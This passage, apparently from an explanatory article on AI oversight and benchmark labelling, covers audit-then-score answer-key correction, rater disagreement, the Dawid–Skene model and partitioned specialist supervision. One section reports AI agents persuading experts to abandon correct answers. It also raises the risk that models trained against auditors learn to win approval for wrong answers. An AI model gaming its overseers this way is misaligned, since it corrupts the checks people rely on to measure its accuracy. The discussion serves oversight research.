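| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted 80 percent of the corrections they should have accepted. In the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong, it persuaded them to drop the right answer 4 times, or about 17 percent of the time. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 5 percent or as high as about 39 percent.

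Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how accurate the key already is. Suppose 900 of a key's 1,000 answers are right, and an AI correctly challenges 50 of the wrong answers but mistakenly challenges 150 of the right ones. An auditor who accepts 80 percent of the sound challenges and 17 percent of the unsound ones repairs 40 answers and spoils about 26. If the AI is more persuasive and the auditor accepts 30 percent of the unsound challenges, the auditor spoils 45 answers and the key gets worse. As a key improves, fewer mistakes remain to be repaired, so the auditor has to accept a smaller share of unsound challenges to keep improving it.

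Audit-then-score also rewards an AI for being persuasive, because its score rises whenever it gets the answer key changed to match its answer. The agents in the experiment had not been trained to get the key changed, but a model trained against the auditors' decisions might well learn to, as models trained on human approval have learned to win approval for wrong answers.

The hidden sentences are one safeguard, because they show whether the key is really improving. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also plan a fresh expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5 percent of the verdicts. They tried accepting a change only when a human and an AI auditor both approved it. This raised accuracy slightly in round two and lowered it slightly in round three, so it blocked good changes as well as bad ones. They intend to use mostly AI auditors in future, with occasional expert checks. This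 saves money but increases the chance that the challenger and the auditor share blind spots.

The main weakness is that errors shared by the AI and the answer key go unaudited, because an audit begins only when the two disagree. In the 16 cases where the expert and the agent were both wrong, no expert found the right answer afterwards. An overseer can reduce this problem by also auditing a random sample of the answers everyone agrees on.

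The agents also rely on published literature and cannot run experiments, so a false finding that nobody has challenged in print will probably pass, and a correct but very recent result may fail. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that, in the week of the Jacobian counterexample, its author asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery, and Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample. An AI challenger with the same outdated knowledge would dispute a correct answer, though an auditor with the explicit rule could reject the challenge in a few minutes.

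### Keeping disagreement in the data

An overseer can store every expert's answer instead of settling each dispute. If eight of ten radiologists see an enlarged heart on an x-ray, the label is 80 percent, and a model scores best by giving a probability of 80 percent. With a majority label, the model would score best by giving 100 percent, the same as for an x-ray on which all ten see one.

Majority labels can also make a model look better than people. The GoEmotions team trained a model on consensus labels for Reddit comments, and Kucharski found that it predicted those labels better than 87 percent of the people whose answers produced them. The model had learned the rule that turned their answers into labels, which does not mean it understood emotions better than they did. It did poorly at first on other collections of emotional text.

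Stored answers show what experts think, which may differ from the truth. If nine in ten physicists share a misconception, 90 percent of the stored answers will be wrong. But unlike a majority label, this record keeps the dissenting answer, so an auditor can find it later and ask for the reasoning behind it.

When a question has one right answer, an overseer can give reliable raters more weight. The classic method is the Dawid–Skene model, which starts from the majority answers and estimates how often each rater departs from them. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Suppose one rater is right 90 percent of the time and says yes, while two others are right 60 percent of the time and say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the raters err independently, the odds in favour of yes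 are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4,

so yes has an 80 percent chance of being right, even though the majority said no.

The method has no outside source of truth, so it estimates reliability from agreement among the experts. If four of five physicists wrongly remember that critical damping is always fastest, the model will rate those four as reliable and the fifth as unreliable. It may then give the fifth less weight on other questions. Mixing in questions with securely known answers, like the hidden sentences in the audit experiment, would let the overseer measure reliability directly.

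The right number of raters depends on what the overseer wants to measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters, using real ratings of content such as toxic comments and offensive language. Most researchers use one to five raters per item, but the simulations showed that this was often too few for repeatable results and that more than ten were often necessary. Extra items help more than extra raters if the aim is only to see whether a model matches the majority, but extra raters are essential for capturing the range of opinion. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

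Five raters are too few to capture the range of opinion on subjective questions, as opposed to questions with one right answer. If 60 percent of people would call a comment toxic, the share in a group of five raters typically differs from that figure by 22 percentage points, and 32 percent of the time most of the group would call the comment non-toxic. With 20 raters, the typical difference falls to 11 points, but 1,000 ratings then cover only 50 comments instead of 200.

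### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions are too broad for any single expert. A patient's symptoms might come from the heart, the lungs, the gut or the nerves, and a cardiologist may only be able to rule out the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial answers.

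Suppose each question has K options and each option has its own specialist. For each question, the overseer picks one specialist at random and asks whether their option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the overseer has the answer, but if the specialist says no, the overseer knows only that this option is wrong. Because the overseer picks at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

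Consider only the questions on which the specialist said no. Let A be the AI's accuracy and m the share of these questions on which the AI picked the ruled-out option. If the AI is right, it never picks that option. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the one ruled out is 1/(K − 1). So

m = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

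and therefore

A = 1 − (K − 1)m.

With four options per question, an AI that 10 percent of the time picks the option a specialist ruled out has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70 percent. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answers or any two specialists to agree.

The price is precision, because ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of a set of full answers takes

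1 + (K − 2)/A

times as many ruled-out options. For four options and an accuracy of 70 percent, that is about 3.9 times as many, and for ten options it is about 12.4 times. The occasional yes makes up some of the loss. With four options, 1,000 questions put to single specialists yield about 250 full answers and 750 ruled-out options, which together are worth about 440 full answers.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones. They also used it in place of ordinary accuracy in an automatic search for better AI agents. The agents improved, so this kind of feedback can be useful for designing an AI as well as grading it.

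The formula depends heavily on each wrong option being equally likely to be ruled out. If experts instead rule out whichever option they find easiest to exclude, they may never rule out a tempting wrong one. An AI that chose such tempting options 30 percent of the time and was otherwise right would then never pick a ruled-out option, and the formula would put its accuracy at 100 percent rather than 70. Choosing the specialist at random prevents this bias as long as every specialist answers yes or no. The bias returns if the specialists responsible for the tempting options often reply that they can't tell and the overseer drops those questions.

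Specialists' mistakes also affect the accuracy estimate more than usual, because the formula multiplies m by K − 1. With four options and an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, m is 0.10 if specialists make no mistakes. If they wrongly reject their own option in 10 percent of the cases where it is correct, and make no other mistakes, m rises to about 0.119 and the estimated accuracy falls to 64 percent. With only one specialist per question, nobody can notice these mistakes. An overseer could ask a second specialist in the same field to judge a sample of the questions, but if the whole field shares a misconception, both will rule out the same correct answer.
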